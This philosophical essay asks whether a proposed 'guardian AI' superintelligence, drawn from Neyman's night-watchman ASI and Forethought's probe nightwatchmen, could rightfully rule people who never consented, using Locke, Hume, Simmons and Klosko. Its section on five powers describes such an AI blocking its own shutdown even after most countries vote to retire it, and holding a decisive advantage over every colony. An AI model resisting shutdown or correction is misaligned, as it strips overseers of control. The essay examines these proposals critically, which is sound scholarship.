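# Consent, philosophical anarchism and the authority of a guardian AI

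## What is a guardian AI, and what would it mean for it to have authority?

A guardian AI is an AI system with a narrow mandate to prevent violence and catastrophe and enough power to enforce it against everyone, including states. Nobody has built one. A few writers have proposed it as a way to get safely through the years when AI becomes superintelligent, meaning far more capable than people at almost everything. They expect those years to be dangerous even if engineers learn to build systems that reliably do what their designers intend. Terrorists could use such systems to make weapons, and a country might start a war to avoid losing the race to build them.

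Most of the people under a guardian AI would never have agreed to it. Political philosophers have studied the same problem in states, asking whether a government has a moral right to rule people who did not choose it and whether those people have a moral duty to obey. A. John Simmons, in *Political Obligation and Authority*, traces the question back almost 2,400 years to Plato's *Crito*, in which Socrates explains why he will not flee Athens to avoid execution. It became central to political philosophy only in early modern Europe, when feudal hierarchies broke down and people stopped accepting the social order as the work of God or nature. Hobbes, Locke, Rousseau and Kant each answered with a form of social contract. Hume thought the contract was largely a fiction, and an unnecessary one, because the usefulness of government was enough to explain the duty to obey. His criticism made the subject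 marginal until H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls revived it in the 1950s.

### Two proposals

In the 2025 post *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Eric Neyman proposed that a leading country or coalition build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) to keep the peace among nations. He pictures the system as the centerpiece of a treaty between the United States and China that prevents a race between them. He assumes that engineers will have basically solved alignment by then, meaning that they can get AI systems to pursue the aims their designers intend.

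The name comes from the night-watchman state, which the philosopher Robert Nozick popularized. This is the smallest government that still keeps the peace. It protects people from violence, theft and other violations of their rights, and it guards its own monopoly on force, for instance by breaking up militias that would stop it from protecting anyone. It provides no welfare. Neyman applies this arrangement to countries, which take roughly the role that citizens have in Nozick's version.

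Neyman's watchman would stop invasions, genocides and large-scale bioterrorism, but leave ordinary murders to national police. If it saw Russia preparing to invade Poland, it would first tell Russia that the invasion could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. It would have to watch the world closely enough to notice such preparations. This is easy with armies and harder with a bioterrorist, though Neyman guesses it would not be very hard.

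The biggest threat to this peace would be another superintelligence. The watchman would therefore prevent anyone from building comparably powerful systems that are not aligned to it, either by stopping training runs that might produce them or by auditing the systems, possibly with extensive oversight of how developers train them. In exchange, it would keep improving itself so that the limit on how powerful everyone else's AI can be could rise. Neyman has no firm view on where it would get the resources for this. The founding powers might supply them at first, and later the watchman might earn its own by participating ethically in the world economy.

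The watchman would also prevent attempts to shut it down or change its aims, except through procedures its founders agree on in advance. Neyman thinks that amending its duties or retiring it should be difficult and require a consensus of the world's major powers. He does not want the rules to name the United States or China, because they may not matter much in a hundred years. Even so, such a rule gives most countries no vote. If the watchman's instructions are unclear, a panel of people or AI systems could interpret them. Alternatively, the watchman could simulate a panel and follow its verdict, or work out what a fair bargain among the world powers would be "in proportion to how much power they have".

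The guardian's duties also include stopping premature claims to other parts of the galaxy (which Neyman compares to a treaty of 1700 trading them away), preventing AI-enforced authoritarianism from becoming permanent, and blocking extortion in negotiations between countries. There might also be exceptions, such as one for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, if China would not sign without one. One commenter on Neyman's post objected that most negotiating tactics are underhanded in some sense and that few nations would give them up. Another reader, who had independently come to a similar idea and called it "Guardian AI", thought that a ban on rival AI systems and engineered plagues was probably feasible but that general peacekeeping was much harder. The scope of these duties matters for any claim to rule, because nearly everyone agrees that somebody should stop a genocide, but there is no such agreement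 about which threats are fair in a negotiation.

Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 26, 2026) puts the guardian aboard spacecraft. The idea also appears in passing in a space supplement to *AI 2040*, a plan from the nonprofit AI Futures Project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the nonprofit wants to delay superintelligence until 2040. Forethought argues that if an aggressor conquered an inhabited galaxy, its neighbors might not learn of it for millions of years and would have little reason to punish anyone. A reckless civilization might also do something that no later punishment could undo, such as triggering a vacuum collapse that spreads at the speed of light, if physics allows it. Forethought concludes that enforcement has to be local and happen before the crime.

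Every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman, though Forethought would in principle exempt slow probes and those that cannot copy themselves. The nightwatchman would hold a decisive strategic advantage in the colony that the probe founds, meaning a lead in power that no one there could overcome. It would enforce a short universal code: respect property rights, do not destroy the universe, and do not create suffering on an astronomical scale. To do so, it would monitor heavy industry and the creation of new superintelligences, audit the use of computing power, and stop any probe from leaving without its own nightwatchman. It might also collect taxes for public goods, which Forethought marks "maybe". The colonists would govern themselves in everything else.

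The nightwatchmen would take updates to their policies from "legitimate authorities", for example when everyone votes to add a prohibition. Forethought doesn't specify who counts as everyone. It acknowledges that the code could lock in a bad policy, that a bug common to all the nightwatchmen could endanger every colony, and that the surveillance may be incompatible with some people's ideas of freedom, self-determination or privacy. If engineers could not give strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code, Forethought "would probably oppose" the scheme.

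That condition is about reliability, and it largely overlaps with Neyman's assumption that alignment is solved. A nightwatchman could fully satisfy the condition in a colony where nobody had ever accepted its rule. A guardian AI that works exactly as its designers promised is harder for critics to argue against than one that malfunctions or exceeds its mandate.

### Power, justification and authority

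Power is the ability to make people do things, by force or threat if necessary. A robber with a gun has power over his victim, and a guardian AI would by design have more power than anyone else.

For Simmons, justifying an institution means showing that it is morally acceptable and better than the alternatives. A town may be better off with its bus company than with any other arrangement, and the company may treat everyone decently, but people who never ride the bus still owe it no fare. This suggests that an institution can be justified without having authority over a particular person.

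Authority is a moral right to rule. On the dominant view, as Simmons describes it, a state with authority has a right to make law within tolerable moral limits, to coerce people who break it, to keep others from setting up as rival governments, and to be obeyed. Some philosophers require less for authority. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) distinguishes a liberty to rule from the power to create duties by giving orders. A government with only the liberty does no wrong in issuing and enforcing its orders, but nobody has a duty to follow them. A legislature uses the power to create duties when it sets a speed limit of 55 miles an hour and thereby makes it a duty to drive no faster.

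Simmons thinks a bare liberty is too little to count as a state's authority. States claim at least that vigilantes and foreign governments must not compete with them, which is a claim on how other people behave. They also claim obedience, not just permission to control people as zookeepers control animals.

A guardian AI could more plausibly resemble the zookeeper than a state could, though Simmons did not have machines in mind. A government depends on most people complying most of the time, because it could never police them all. A sufficiently powerful guardian might stop every forbidden act without anyone's cooperation, and its defenders could then say that it needs only permission to use force. But both proposals include a ban on rivals, and the guardian's defenders would presumably say that people do wrong by building one, not just that the guardian may stop them if it can. They would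 then be claiming for the guardian part of the authority that states claim.

Political obligation is the counterpart of authority. It is a general moral duty to obey and support an institution because it is the authority. Murder is illegal, but Simmons points out that the duty not to murder is not a political obligation, because it would hold without the law. If someone has promised his mother not to steal, the duty created by that promise is not a political obligation either.

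Philosophers call a duty content-independent when it comes from the source of an order and not from the order's merits. If a driver on an empty road has a duty to keep to 55 even when she sees no danger in doing 65, it is because the legislature set the limit. Such duties have bounds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a manager may tell employees to do a task one way, and they have a duty to do it that way even if another would be more efficient. But the manager may lack the authority to decide whether the task is dangerous or immoral.

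A guardian AI's authority, in this sense, does not depend on how people feel about it. Social scientists often call a government legitimate when its subjects believe that it is. Simmons objects that a government could then gain legitimacy by misleading or indoctrinating its subjects, and he notes that people have felt bound to submit to all kinds of domination. His objection is stronger for an AI system that is very good at persuasion, because widespread loyalty to such a system would be poor evidence of its right to rule.

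### The programmer and the training run

Imagine that the major powers have signed a treaty and built a guardian AI. A programmer in a small country that never signed is in charge of a large training run, the long and expensive computation that produces a new AI model. The run is legal there. The guardian orders her to stop because the treaty forbids runs above a certain size unless the model will be aligned to the guardian, and hers will not be. She means no harm but cannot prove that her model would be safe, and nobody can prove that it would be dangerous.

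The guardian has the power to stop her, but that leaves three separate questions. The first, about justification, is whether the world is better with the guardian than without it. The second is whether the guardian may cut the electricity to her data center if she carries on. The third is whether she has a duty to stop because it told her to.

Suppose her run would have produced something catastrophic. Then she ought to stop once she learns of the danger, whether from the guardian, a colleague or an anonymous email. Now suppose the run is harmless, and the rule covers it only because the treaty's drafters left a wide safety margin. The danger no longer gives her a reason to stop. If she still has a duty to comply because the order came from the guardian, the guardian has authority over her. A theory of authority is therefore tested by the harmless run, which is a larger-scale version of the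 driver's empty road.

### What philosophical anarchists deny

Political anarchists hold that people should oppose states and, if possible, abolish them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anarchism* (2017) quotes the Russian revolutionary Mikhail Bakunin, who called a state without slavery unthinkable and said this was why he was an enemy of the state. Philosophical anarchists make the smaller claim that states lack authority, which does not imply that anyone should abolish them. Simmons, a philosophical anarchist, concludes only that people should decide case by case how to treat the state, without a presumption in favor of obedience. Much of what governments do is useful, and undermining it can be wrong for ordinary moral reasons.

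Someone could likewise be glad that a guardian AI exists, condemn any attempt to sabotage it, and even urge the programmer to stop because the run looks risky, while denying that the programmer has a duty to obey the guardian.

Philosophical anarchists disagree about how far to take their denial of state authority. In a 1970 book, Robert Paul Wolff argued that no state, or almost none, could have authority. He took authority to be a right to be obeyed, and thought it incompatible with people's continuing obligation to be as autonomous as they can, which means deciding for themselves what to do. He made an exception for a direct democracy in which everyone agrees to every law, but thought the conditions it requires too restrictive for there to be serious hope of one ever existing. This is a priori anarchism, since it rests on what authority and autonomy are rather than on facts about particular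 governments. Simmons defends an a posteriori version. He allows that a state could have authority, for example an ideally free and just democracy founded on a real contract among its members, but argues that existing states lack it.

If Wolff is right, better engineering and a fairer treaty would not give a guardian AI authority over the programmer. On Simmons's view, its authority depends largely on how it comes to power. Nobody has built a guardian AI yet, so its founders could still try to meet the standard that existing states have failed to meet.

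### Three kinds of answer

Simmons sorts attempts to ground authority into three kinds and finds the beginnings of all three in the *Crito*, where Socrates imagines the Laws of Athens arguing with him.

Transactional accounts base a state's authority over a person on their past dealings. In Plato's Crito, the Laws remind Socrates that he benefited from Athens, and that he agreed to do what it demanded by staying after he saw how it ran its courts. Consent theories develop the argument from agreement, while theories of gratitude and fair play develop the argument from benefits. Fair play theories hold that people who gain from others' sacrifices in a cooperative scheme owe a share of the sacrifice themselves.

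Associative accounts base the duty to obey on who the person is. The Laws tell Socrates that Athens begot him and brought him up, so he owes it obedience as a child does a parent. Simmons rejects such accounts because a role creates real duties only if it is morally defensible. A citizen of the Third Reich who felt bound to reveal where Jews were hiding had no duty to do so. Simmons argues that whatever makes a role defensible is the source of the duty, and membership adds nothing to it. A guardian AI would face a further difficulty at its founding, when nobody would yet have grown up as a member of anything it ruled. People born in a colony under one of Forethought's nightwatchmen might come to see themselves as members, but Simmons's reply would apply to them as well.

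Natural duty accounts don't depend on any history between ruler and ruled. The Laws accuse Socrates of trying to destroy the city by escaping, and on one reading this is wrong because Athens is a just city and everyone has a duty not to subvert just institutions. Simmons also places utilitarian arguments in this family, and alongside them he discusses the argument that authority belongs to whoever performs a necessary task. He moves hypothetical consent here too, because an argument about what ideally rational people would agree to depends on the good qualities of the state and not on anyone's actual agreement. Simmons does not separately treat the argument from a ruler's better judgment, but it seems closest to this family because it too can be made without relying on any act by the subject.

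Each family of accounts requires something different to be true of the programmer. A transactional account requires that she did or received something that gives her a duty to obey, and she signed nothing. A natural duty account can apply to her even in a country outside the treaty, provided that the guardian is just or its task is important enough. But it must also explain why she owes obedience to this guardian rather than any other just institution, which philosophers call the particularity problem.

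### Five powers

"Authority" can include many different powers, and an argument for one may not support another. An argument for letting a guardian defend Poland from an invasion, for example, may not justify letting it tax a colony. Together, the two proposals would give a guardian five powers, each of which needs its own justification.

1. To stop an imminent attack. The guardian destroys an invader's weapons or intercepts an engineered virus before someone releases it. The programmer's run would fall under this power only if it were itself about to cause such harm, and nobody has shown that.

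2. To inspect. The guardian looks into laboratories, factories and data centers, including those of people whom nobody suspects of anything. It had to examine the programmer's computers, or at least measure how much power they drew, before it could know that she was running anything large.

3. To forbid rivals. The order to stop the training run is an exercise of this power. It applies to her because of what her model might become able to do, whatever she intends to do with it.

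4. To resist shutdown or change. Suppose that the programmer's government, joined by most of the world's smaller countries, votes to retire the guardian, and one major power refuses. Under Neyman's amendment rule the guardian stays in place and blocks any attempt to switch it off.

5. To draw on other people's resources. Forethought's possible tax is the clearest example. The programmer might receive a bill for her share of the cost of the inspections, or the guardian might requisition her idle processors to search for a virus.

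## Does living under a guardian AI's protection count as consent to it?

The programmer whose training run the guardian stopped never explicitly agreed to its rule. But she has lived under its protection, perhaps for years, and in that time no army has invaded her country and no engineered virus has reached her city. A defender of the guardian could argue that she accepted its rule by staying and enjoying the peace. John Locke made this argument for governments in the 17th century, and philosophers have debated it ever since.

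### Locke's guests

Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) begins from the claim that people are by nature free, equal and independent, so nobody can come under another's political power without his own consent. Any group may agree to form a government, because this leaves everyone else as free as they were before. (A guardian founded by treaty is already in some trouble here, since its ban on rival AI systems reaches people in countries that never joined.)

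Parents cannot consent for their children either. Locke argues that if an English couple has a child in France, the child is born a subject of neither king and may join whichever country he likes when he grows up. Each person therefore has to consent separately when he comes of age. Locke thinks people fail to notice this consent because it is given one person at a time, and so they suppose that they are subjects by birth.

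Hardly anyone swears an oath to a government, so Locke relies on tacit consent, which people give, in effect, just by being inside a government's borders. He argues that anyone who owns land there, takes a lodging for a week or merely travels freely on the highway consents in this way, and must obey the government's laws for as long as they do so.

In Locke's account, tacit consent binds people less permanently than express consent. Someone who expressly agrees to join a commonwealth becomes a member for good, unless the government collapses or formally releases him. Someone who has consented only tacitly is not a member. Locke compares him to a guest in another man's household, who must follow the house rules while he stays. A foreigner can live his whole life in a country and obey its laws without becoming a member. A landowner who has consented only tacitly can sell his land, leave, and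 join another commonwealth or start a new one with others in any empty part of the world.

On this view the programmer would be the guardian's guest, and would have to keep its rules, including the rule about large training runs, only until she chose to leave. Locke thought history was full of people who had left the governments they were born under and founded new ones elsewhere, "as long as there was room enough". A guardian that covers the whole Earth leaves no room, because even if she moves to another country, the same guardian will be in charge of training runs there.

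### Hume's ship

Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that a person can consent tacitly only if he thinks the matter depends on his choice. Most people believe that they owe allegiance to their government by birth, so it would be absurd to infer a choice from their behavior.

Hume also doubted that most people could leave. A poor peasant or artisan knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. To say that he freely chooses to stay is like saying that a man who was carried onto a ship asleep freely accepts the captain's rule, though he could leave only by leaping into the ocean and drowning.

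Some rulers have forbidden their subjects even to leave. Hume mentions that the Muscovites once prohibited travel abroad on pain of death. He says nobody supposes that such a law frees the subjects from their allegiance, yet it plainly takes away their choice. He adds that settlers who went to an uninhabited region to recover their natural freedom would soon find their old prince still claiming them as his subjects.

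Both cases have close parallels in the guardian proposals. In Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the ban on premature claims to space includes stopping a country's probes, so the guardian would block the only way out of its territory for at least some time. Forethought goes further and says that colonists should not be free to set off and govern themselves entirely. They could travel to another galaxy and still be under a copy of the same nightwatchman, which would have travelled with them.

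Hume thought that a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its ruler and laws comes close to giving real tacit consent. A colonist who boards a probe knowing that a nightwatchman is on it is rather like this foreigner. But the foreigner can compare his new prince with his old one, while the colonist chooses where to live and has no say in whether to live under a nightwatchman. His children, born in the colony, won't have chosen even the place, which puts them in the position of Hume's sleeping passenger.

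### When silence is an answer

Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, agrees with Hume about residence but thinks that tacit consent is real and fairly common. In his example, the chairman of a company's board announces that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and that attendance will be mandatory. He asks whether anyone objects, and nobody speaks. The members' silence gives him a right he does not normally have, to reschedule the meeting, and obliges them to attend just as firmly as saying "aye" would have.

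For Simmons, consenting means giving someone a special right to act where normally only you are free to act, and taking on a duty not to interfere. Consent must be intentional and voluntary. He sets five conditions that silence must meet to count as consent. Simmons was writing about governments, and a guardian AI could meet some of his conditions much better than any government has.

The first is that the situation makes it perfectly clear that consent is called for, and that the person knows this. A board member who has fallen asleep does not consent by staying silent. Most citizens fail this test because nobody has ever asked for their consent. By default the programmer would fail it too, because she would hear about the guardian on the news after it was already in place. But a superintelligent guardian could easily ask her. It could write to everyone on Earth in their own language, explain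 what it does and what their silence would mean, and answer all their questions.

People must also have a reasonable period in which to object, and they must know how to do it. The guardian could give everyone a year and accept objections by phone, by letter or in person.

Simmons next requires that people know when that period ends. In the boardroom the ending is informal, since everyone can tell when Jones has moved on. The guardian could set a date and send reminders, and anyone born later could have their own one-year period starting when they turn 18.

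The guardian's case holds up so far, but when Jones asks for objections, an objection might actually keep the meeting on Thursday. If he had said that the meeting was moving whatever anyone thought, the silence that followed would not have been consent, because people would just have been noting the new date. If the guardian will forbid large training runs whether or not the programmer objects, then its letter is an announcement, however politely it asks for her views, and she has no permission to give or withhold. This is close to Hume's point that people can consent only if they think the matter depends on their choice.

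Simmons's fourth condition is that objecting must be reasonably easy. He imagines a board that breaks it by requiring objectors to turn a perfect back handspring. Replying "no" to a letter is easy enough, but the condition fails if the programmer can object only by leaving, because that would mean leaving the planet.

Finally, the consequences of objecting must not be extremely bad. If Jones asks objectors to cut off an arm at the elbow, nobody's silence counts as consent. The same is true if Jones is the local magistrate and jails everyone who disagrees with him. Ordinary awkwardness doesn't invalidate consent, so a member who keeps quiet because he is nervous of Jones or wants a lift to the train station has still consented.

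A guardian AI is always in the position of the magistrate, because it has the power to crush the programmer whose consent it asks for. Even if it promised never to punish a refusal, its job would give it a reason to pay attention to refusals, since someone who rejects a ban on dangerous AI is probably more likely to build dangerous AI. The programmer might reasonably expect a "no" to bring closer inspection of her computers. To make her silence count as consent, the guardian would have to commit itself to ignoring evidence that a good guardian would normally use, and she would have to believe that it meant to keep that commitment.

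Some philosophers think that Simmons asks for too much. Joseph Raz rejected his requirement that a person who consents must intend to take on a duty. *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent* gives Raz's example of a park with a notice saying that everyone who enters must keep certain rules. A visitor typically goes in only to enjoy herself. Instead of an intention, Raz requires her to believe that her behavior will change another person's rights or duties, that it will do so because she acts with this belief, and that onlookers will understand it that way. This looser definition can count the visitor as consenting, but it does not help the guardian much, because the programmer is like someone who was already in the park when the notice went up.

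Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, defends Locke by treating tacit consent as a lawyer might, as a reasonable presumption that a person has actually consented, which evidence can rebut. A guardian could perhaps presume on these grounds that most quiet, contented people accept its rule. The programmer could rebut the presumption in her own case by telling the guardian that she does not accept its rule.

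### Acting as if she had agreed

According to Simmons, Locke thought that traveling on a highway was a way of consenting because he confused signs of consent with acts that only "imply" it. A sign of consent is an act that counts, in its context, as expressing an intention to consent. Raising a hand can be a sign, and so can the board's silence. An act that implies consent is connected with agreeing in some other way, and Simmons distinguishes three such connections.

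Welcoming a guardian AI's protection may show that a person would have agreed to it if asked. Suppose a programmer once told a friend how relieved she was that the guardian existed. Her remark suggests she might have said yes, but nobody asked her.

An act may also make no sense unless the person is ready to agree. If she has lectured her colleagues that only an idiot would refuse the guardian, she would look foolish refusing it herself, but she still hasn't accepted it.

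Or the act may give her the same moral obligations she would have had if she had consented. Someone who joins a game of baseball may have to abide by the umpire's decisions even though he never consented to them. Simmons thinks Locke had this kind of act in mind. It seems wrong to enjoy the roads and the protection of the police while rejecting the government that provides them, and Locke called enjoying such benefits consent. If there is a duty here, Simmons says, it comes from fairness or gratitude, and the guardian's defenders would have to argue for it on those grounds. He thinks people who treat voting as consent make a similar mistake.

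Simmons also distinguishes consent as an act from consent as an attitude of approval. Approving of a government doesn't give anyone a duty to obey it. A person who has consented stays bound even if she comes to hate what she agreed to, so Simmons rejects the popular argument that outlaws and spies could never have consented to the governments they work against.

The distinction matters more for a guardian AI than for a government, because a guardian could know people's attitudes extremely well. It might predict with near certainty, from the programmer's messages and habits, that she would say yes if it asked. It still would not have her consent, just as a bank that correctly predicts you will take out a loan has not yet lent you money.

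A defender might reply that consent hardly matters if the guardian is good. Some readers, including Hanna Pitkin, find this idea in Locke. Pitkin asked why he stressed consent so much if it was going to include everything people do. Since Locke also held that nobody can be bound to a tyranny, she concluded that the real source of obligation in his theory is the quality of the government. Simmons disagrees. If I promise to help a friend commit a murder, the promise doesn't bind me, but a promise to give him half my income does. I owe him the money because I promised it, and the fact that giving it away is harmless only means that nothing cancels the promise. In the same way, Locke can say that consent binds people only to decent governments without saying that decency can replace consent.

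This fits the purpose Simmons sees in consent theory, which is to protect a person's freedom to choose her political ties, even when the government on offer would do her only good. So she is entitled to refuse even a perfectly reliable guardian.

### Making it possible to refuse

If the problem is that people never had a choice, perhaps someone could offer them one. In Plato's *Crito*, the Laws say that Athens let any dissatisfied citizen take his property and go wherever he liked. Simmons finds this much more plausible than Locke's claim that merely travelling on a country's highway counts as consent. The philosopher Joseph Tussman argued that a formal choice of this kind would make residence a sign of consent, and that staying would still be voluntary even if emigrating were unpleasant.

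Simmons is not convinced, because most people value home, family and friends above all, and cannot pack these "on the boat with one's books and television set". Paying for poor people to move would help Hume's peasant, who can't afford to leave, but it would not replace what they left behind. Losing home, family and friends may be a small disaster, so a choice between consent and emigration may always fail the condition that objecting must not harm the objector too much. In *Political Obligation and Authority*, Simmons adds that nobody has a real alternative to living in some state or other. The guardian makes this problem worse, because people can at least choose between states, while there is only one guardian.

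Harry Beran's *The Consent Theory of Political Obligation* (1987) gives the most developed defense of such a choice. *Reformist Consent and Political Obligation* (Klosko, 1991) describes two of Beran's examples. In one, a man who will die without hospital treatment has to promise to follow the hospital's rules before it will admit him. In the other, a woman who is innocent of a murder will be convicted unless she promises a lawyer a large fee. Neither likes the terms, and the alternative is terrible, but both promises bind. Being able to make them gives these people more options. Beran concludes that a promise made to avoid emigration can bind as well.

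Klosko replies that the hospital did not make the patient ill. If an agent of the hospital had infected him with a virus that only the hospital could cure, and the hospital then demanded half his income for life, his promise to pay would be worthless. A promise binds only if the person who receives it did not create the predicament in order to get the promise. A state that tells someone to consent or leave has itself created his predicament.

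A guardian AI has a better case than a state on one point. Terrorists with engineered viruses are a danger whether or not the guardian exists, so an offer of protection from them resembles the hospital's offer, while a demand to consent or leave the planet does not. The position of the guardian's founders is less clear, because the race between the United States and China is one of the main dangers that Neyman's guardian is there to remove. The two countries presumably did not start racing to extract anyone's consent, but Klosko would count even actions only loosely connected with the eventual demand. On that reading, the founders are closer to the hospital that spread the virus.

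The programmer might want to refuse consent and stay where she is. Klosko considers Michael Walzer's suggestion that citizens could choose to become "resident aliens at home", giving up their political rights and avoiding military service except in emergencies. He points out that they would still have to obey the law, so their duty to obey cannot come from consent. A guardian could offer the programmer the same status. She would give up any say in amending its rules, though under Neyman's scheme she has none anyway because her country isn't a major power. The ban on her training run would still apply.

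A harsher option is to withdraw protection from people who refuse. Klosko calls this "Hobbes's choice" and imagines the police ignoring their calls for help, perhaps recognizing them by special clothing. This is not coercive if it only returns them to the situation they would be in without a state. But without a state they could band together to defend themselves, and no functioning state can allow private armies, so they would have neither the state's protection nor their own. The problem is even clearer with the guardian, because the programmer's best defense against other people's AI might be a powerful AI of her own, which the guardian exists to forbid. The guardian probably couldn't withdraw its protection from her anyway, since intercepting a virus protects everyone who might have caught it.

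### A territory for dissenters

Klosko reports that Beran also suggested a state could allow groups to secede and set aside a dissenters' territory for people who refuse to consent but have no state of their own to go to. Staying in the rest of the country would then be a stronger sign of consent, because people would have somewhere else to live.

Klosko quickly dismisses the territory because Beran says little about what it would be like, and because moving there has all the disadvantages of emigration plus a stigma. Secession is more attractive, but it helps only people who live where a majority wants it and who would willingly accept the new government. Beran mentions secession by single persons or families but does not pursue it.

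A guardian AI could offer better terms than any state. If superintelligence makes people as rich as its advocates expect, the guardian's founders could pay to move whole families and neighborhoods together to somewhere pleasant, and build them houses before they arrive. People would still lose the towns they grew up in, but this would answer much of Simmons's objection. The programmer might not have to move at all. Her country never signed the treaty, so if most of its people reject the guardian and accept their own government, it is already a dissenters' territory and the guardian would only have to leave it alone.

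If the guardian left the territory alone, her training run would continue. If her model turned out to be a superintelligence with other aims, it could threaten people on every continent, and so could a virus from an unpoliced laboratory across the street. The territory would be an obvious place to go for anyone who wanted to build either. An army there would be less of a problem, since the guardian could confront it at the border.

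Even if the guardian policed only the border, it might still end up ruling the dissenters inside. It could search travelers and cargo, and keep out the specialized chips that large training runs need. But to know whether this was working, it would have to know what people inside were building. It might learn something from outside, for example by measuring the heat from data centers by satellite. If it saw a large data center and did nothing, the measurement would be pointless. If it shut the data center down, the dissenters would be living under the rule they had moved there to escape. It could instead seal the territory completely, but a place that nobody and nothing can leave is a prison, and people who stay out of prison haven't thereby consented to the government outside.

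A partial exemption looks more workable. As the guardian improved, it might come to ignore systems in the territory that would count as large today. It could also give up some of its powers there, such as taxing the dissenters or overseeing their negotiations with other countries. Someone outside the territory who knew this and could easily move there, but stayed put, might then have consented to being taxed, much as Jones's board consented to the Tuesday meeting. But nobody anywhere would have consented to the ban on rivals or the inspections that enforce it, because those would apply in the territory too.

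Distance doesn't solve the problem either. The vacuum collapse Forethought worries about would eventually destroy any place that light from the accident can reach. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off in the very distant future, once people have settled every star system they can reach and the galaxies have drifted so far apart that nothing in one can affect another. Reckless inhabitants could then destroy only their own galaxy, though nobody outside could stop them from creating suffering there. The guardian could safely leave such a galaxy to dissenters, but dissenters from anywhere else could never reach it.

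## Could people consent to a guardian AI by treaty, referendum or simulated agreement?

The founders of a guardian AI could ask people for explicit agreement before the guardian starts work, rather than treat silence as consent. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the major powers sign a compromise that sets out the guardian's duties, then watch its training closely enough to be sure that nobody has hidden other instructions in it. Everyone else could vote on the result. If asking eight billion people proved too slow, a superintelligence might work out what they would say.

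### Signing for someone else

People often let others agree for them. A woman selling her house from abroad can give her brother power of attorney. His signature then binds her as her own would, because she appointed him, and only for that sale. Consent by proxy can therefore be real consent, but it has to start with something the person herself did.

Few people have appointed their government in this way. *Justification and Legitimacy* (Simmons 1999) defends the Lockean view that a government gets its rights from the state, which gets them from members who each consented to hand them over. A government therefore has no authority over people who never consented, and can't pass any on. If the US government has no right to rule a particular American, it can't give the guardian that right by signing a treaty.

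Even if every American had consented to the government, that consent would not necessarily let it transfer its authority to a guardian AI. A brother with power of attorney cannot hand the job to a stranger, and Locke held that a legislature may not transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else, because the people entrusted it to that legislature. A treaty that creates a guardian no government can overrule gives away governments' final say, unlike a treaty limiting warheads, which leaves them in charge. People who voted for a president because of her tax policy have hardly authorized her to give that away.

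The treaty would still create obligations among the governments that signed it. If Russia promised not to invade its neighbors and agreed that the guardian could enforce the promise, it would have no grounds to complain when the guardian did so. This covers much of what Neyman wants, since his guardian deals mostly with countries, but it doesn't cover the programmer, whose government never signed. Two households can't impose a curfew on a third by agreeing to one themselves, and likewise, under international law, a treaty creates no duties for a country that has not accepted it.

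Neyman compares the negotiations to those over the United States Constitution. The states disagreed about the slave trade and about how many representatives each should have, but they compromised because they all had so much to gain from a union. The comparison makes a treaty look achievable, but it also shows that a compromise can harm people who aren't represented in the negotiations. The enslaved had no delegates, and the compromise on the slave trade barred Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. Similarly, if China would sign only in return for an exception allowing it to invade Taiwan, the people of Taiwan would bear the harm.

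### The treaty of 1700

Neyman's own argument against countries claiming parts of space too early also applies to agreements of this kind. He imagines that in 1700 England gave the other major powers parts of Canada in exchange for the whole Milky Way outside the Earth. He thinks people today should regard such a treaty as illegitimate, for two reasons. The major powers of 1700 do not speak for current and future people, and they did not give informed consent, because they had no idea how much they were giving up.

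The first reason seems to apply equally to the guardian's founding treaty. The major powers that sign it will not represent the people of 2300, or even most of the smaller countries today.

A defender could reply that the two treaties differ greatly. England's treaty gives away almost everything there is, forever. The guardian mostly keeps the peace, leaves the large decisions to later generations, and has explicit instructions to stop anyone from making them early. On this view, the guardian does later generations much less harm, just as a trustee who locks a child's inheritance in a safe harms her much less than one who sells it.

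That is a good argument for preferring the guardian's treaty, but it doesn't answer the complaint about who signed it. Suppose the powers of 1700 had instead reserved the galaxy for all of humanity in equal shares. People today might gladly keep to that arrangement because it is fair, but not because William III had agreed to it on their behalf. Similarly, the people of 2300 might have good reasons to support the guardian, but the fact that the founders signed the treaty would not be one of them.

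Founders could do more about the second reason. Governments today know more about AI than anyone in 1700 knew about the galaxy, and Neyman expects AI systems to help them find compromises. But some of what governments would be giving up is still hard to see. One commenter on his post pointed out that war is currently the last resort in every negotiation between countries. If the guardian bans war, much depends on what happens instead when talks fail. On Earth everyone could keep the property they have, but nobody owns the rest of the solar system yet, so there is no obvious default there. A government could sign the treaty without realizing that it had lost its bargaining position in space. A short first term would limit the damage from such mistakes, but no change to the text would make the signatories representatives of people not yet born.

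### A vote of the whole world

A referendum would at least give living people a vote. If 90 percent of the world's adults voted for the guardian, it would have a larger mandate than any government in history, but several hundred million people would have voted against it.

Simmons holds that a state's authority over each person must be established separately. A state can be fully legitimate toward one resident and not at all toward her neighbor, in which case its overall legitimacy is partial. On this view, a referendum could at best give the guardian AI authority over the people who voted yes.

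This can seem too strict, because people are used to accepting votes they lose. Locke's explanation was that when people form a community, each of them agrees to join and to let the majority decide. A member of a chess club who votes against higher fees has to pay them if she loses, because she joined a club that settles its fees by voting. The world's population has never joined anything like that club. Holding a vote on whether to be bound by votes would not help, because the losers could raise the same objection.

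Some liberals require less than unanimous consent. Simmons cites Harry Brighouse's description of a widely shared view that a government is legitimate if reasonable people would consent to it and at least a majority of its subjects actually have. A guardian might well pass both tests. But if the programmer voted no, only other people have consented, so any authority the guardian has over her must rest on the claim about what reasonable people would accept.

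Even a yes vote may not be consent. Simmons argues that voting in an ordinary election isn't, because everyone assumes that citizens have the same obligations whether or not they vote. A referendum on the guardian could avoid this problem by asking separately whether there should be a guardian and whether the voter personally accepts a duty to obey it. Only the second question is a request for consent. Many people might answer yes to the first and no to the second, just as someone can vote for a new sports center without wanting to become a member.

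On the Lockean view, as Simmons explains it, an institution such as the guardian may defend itself against people who actively try to undermine it, and may protect its willing members. But people who decline to take part are not attacking it. If the institution cannot survive without them, that shows it has no right to coerce them into supporting it.

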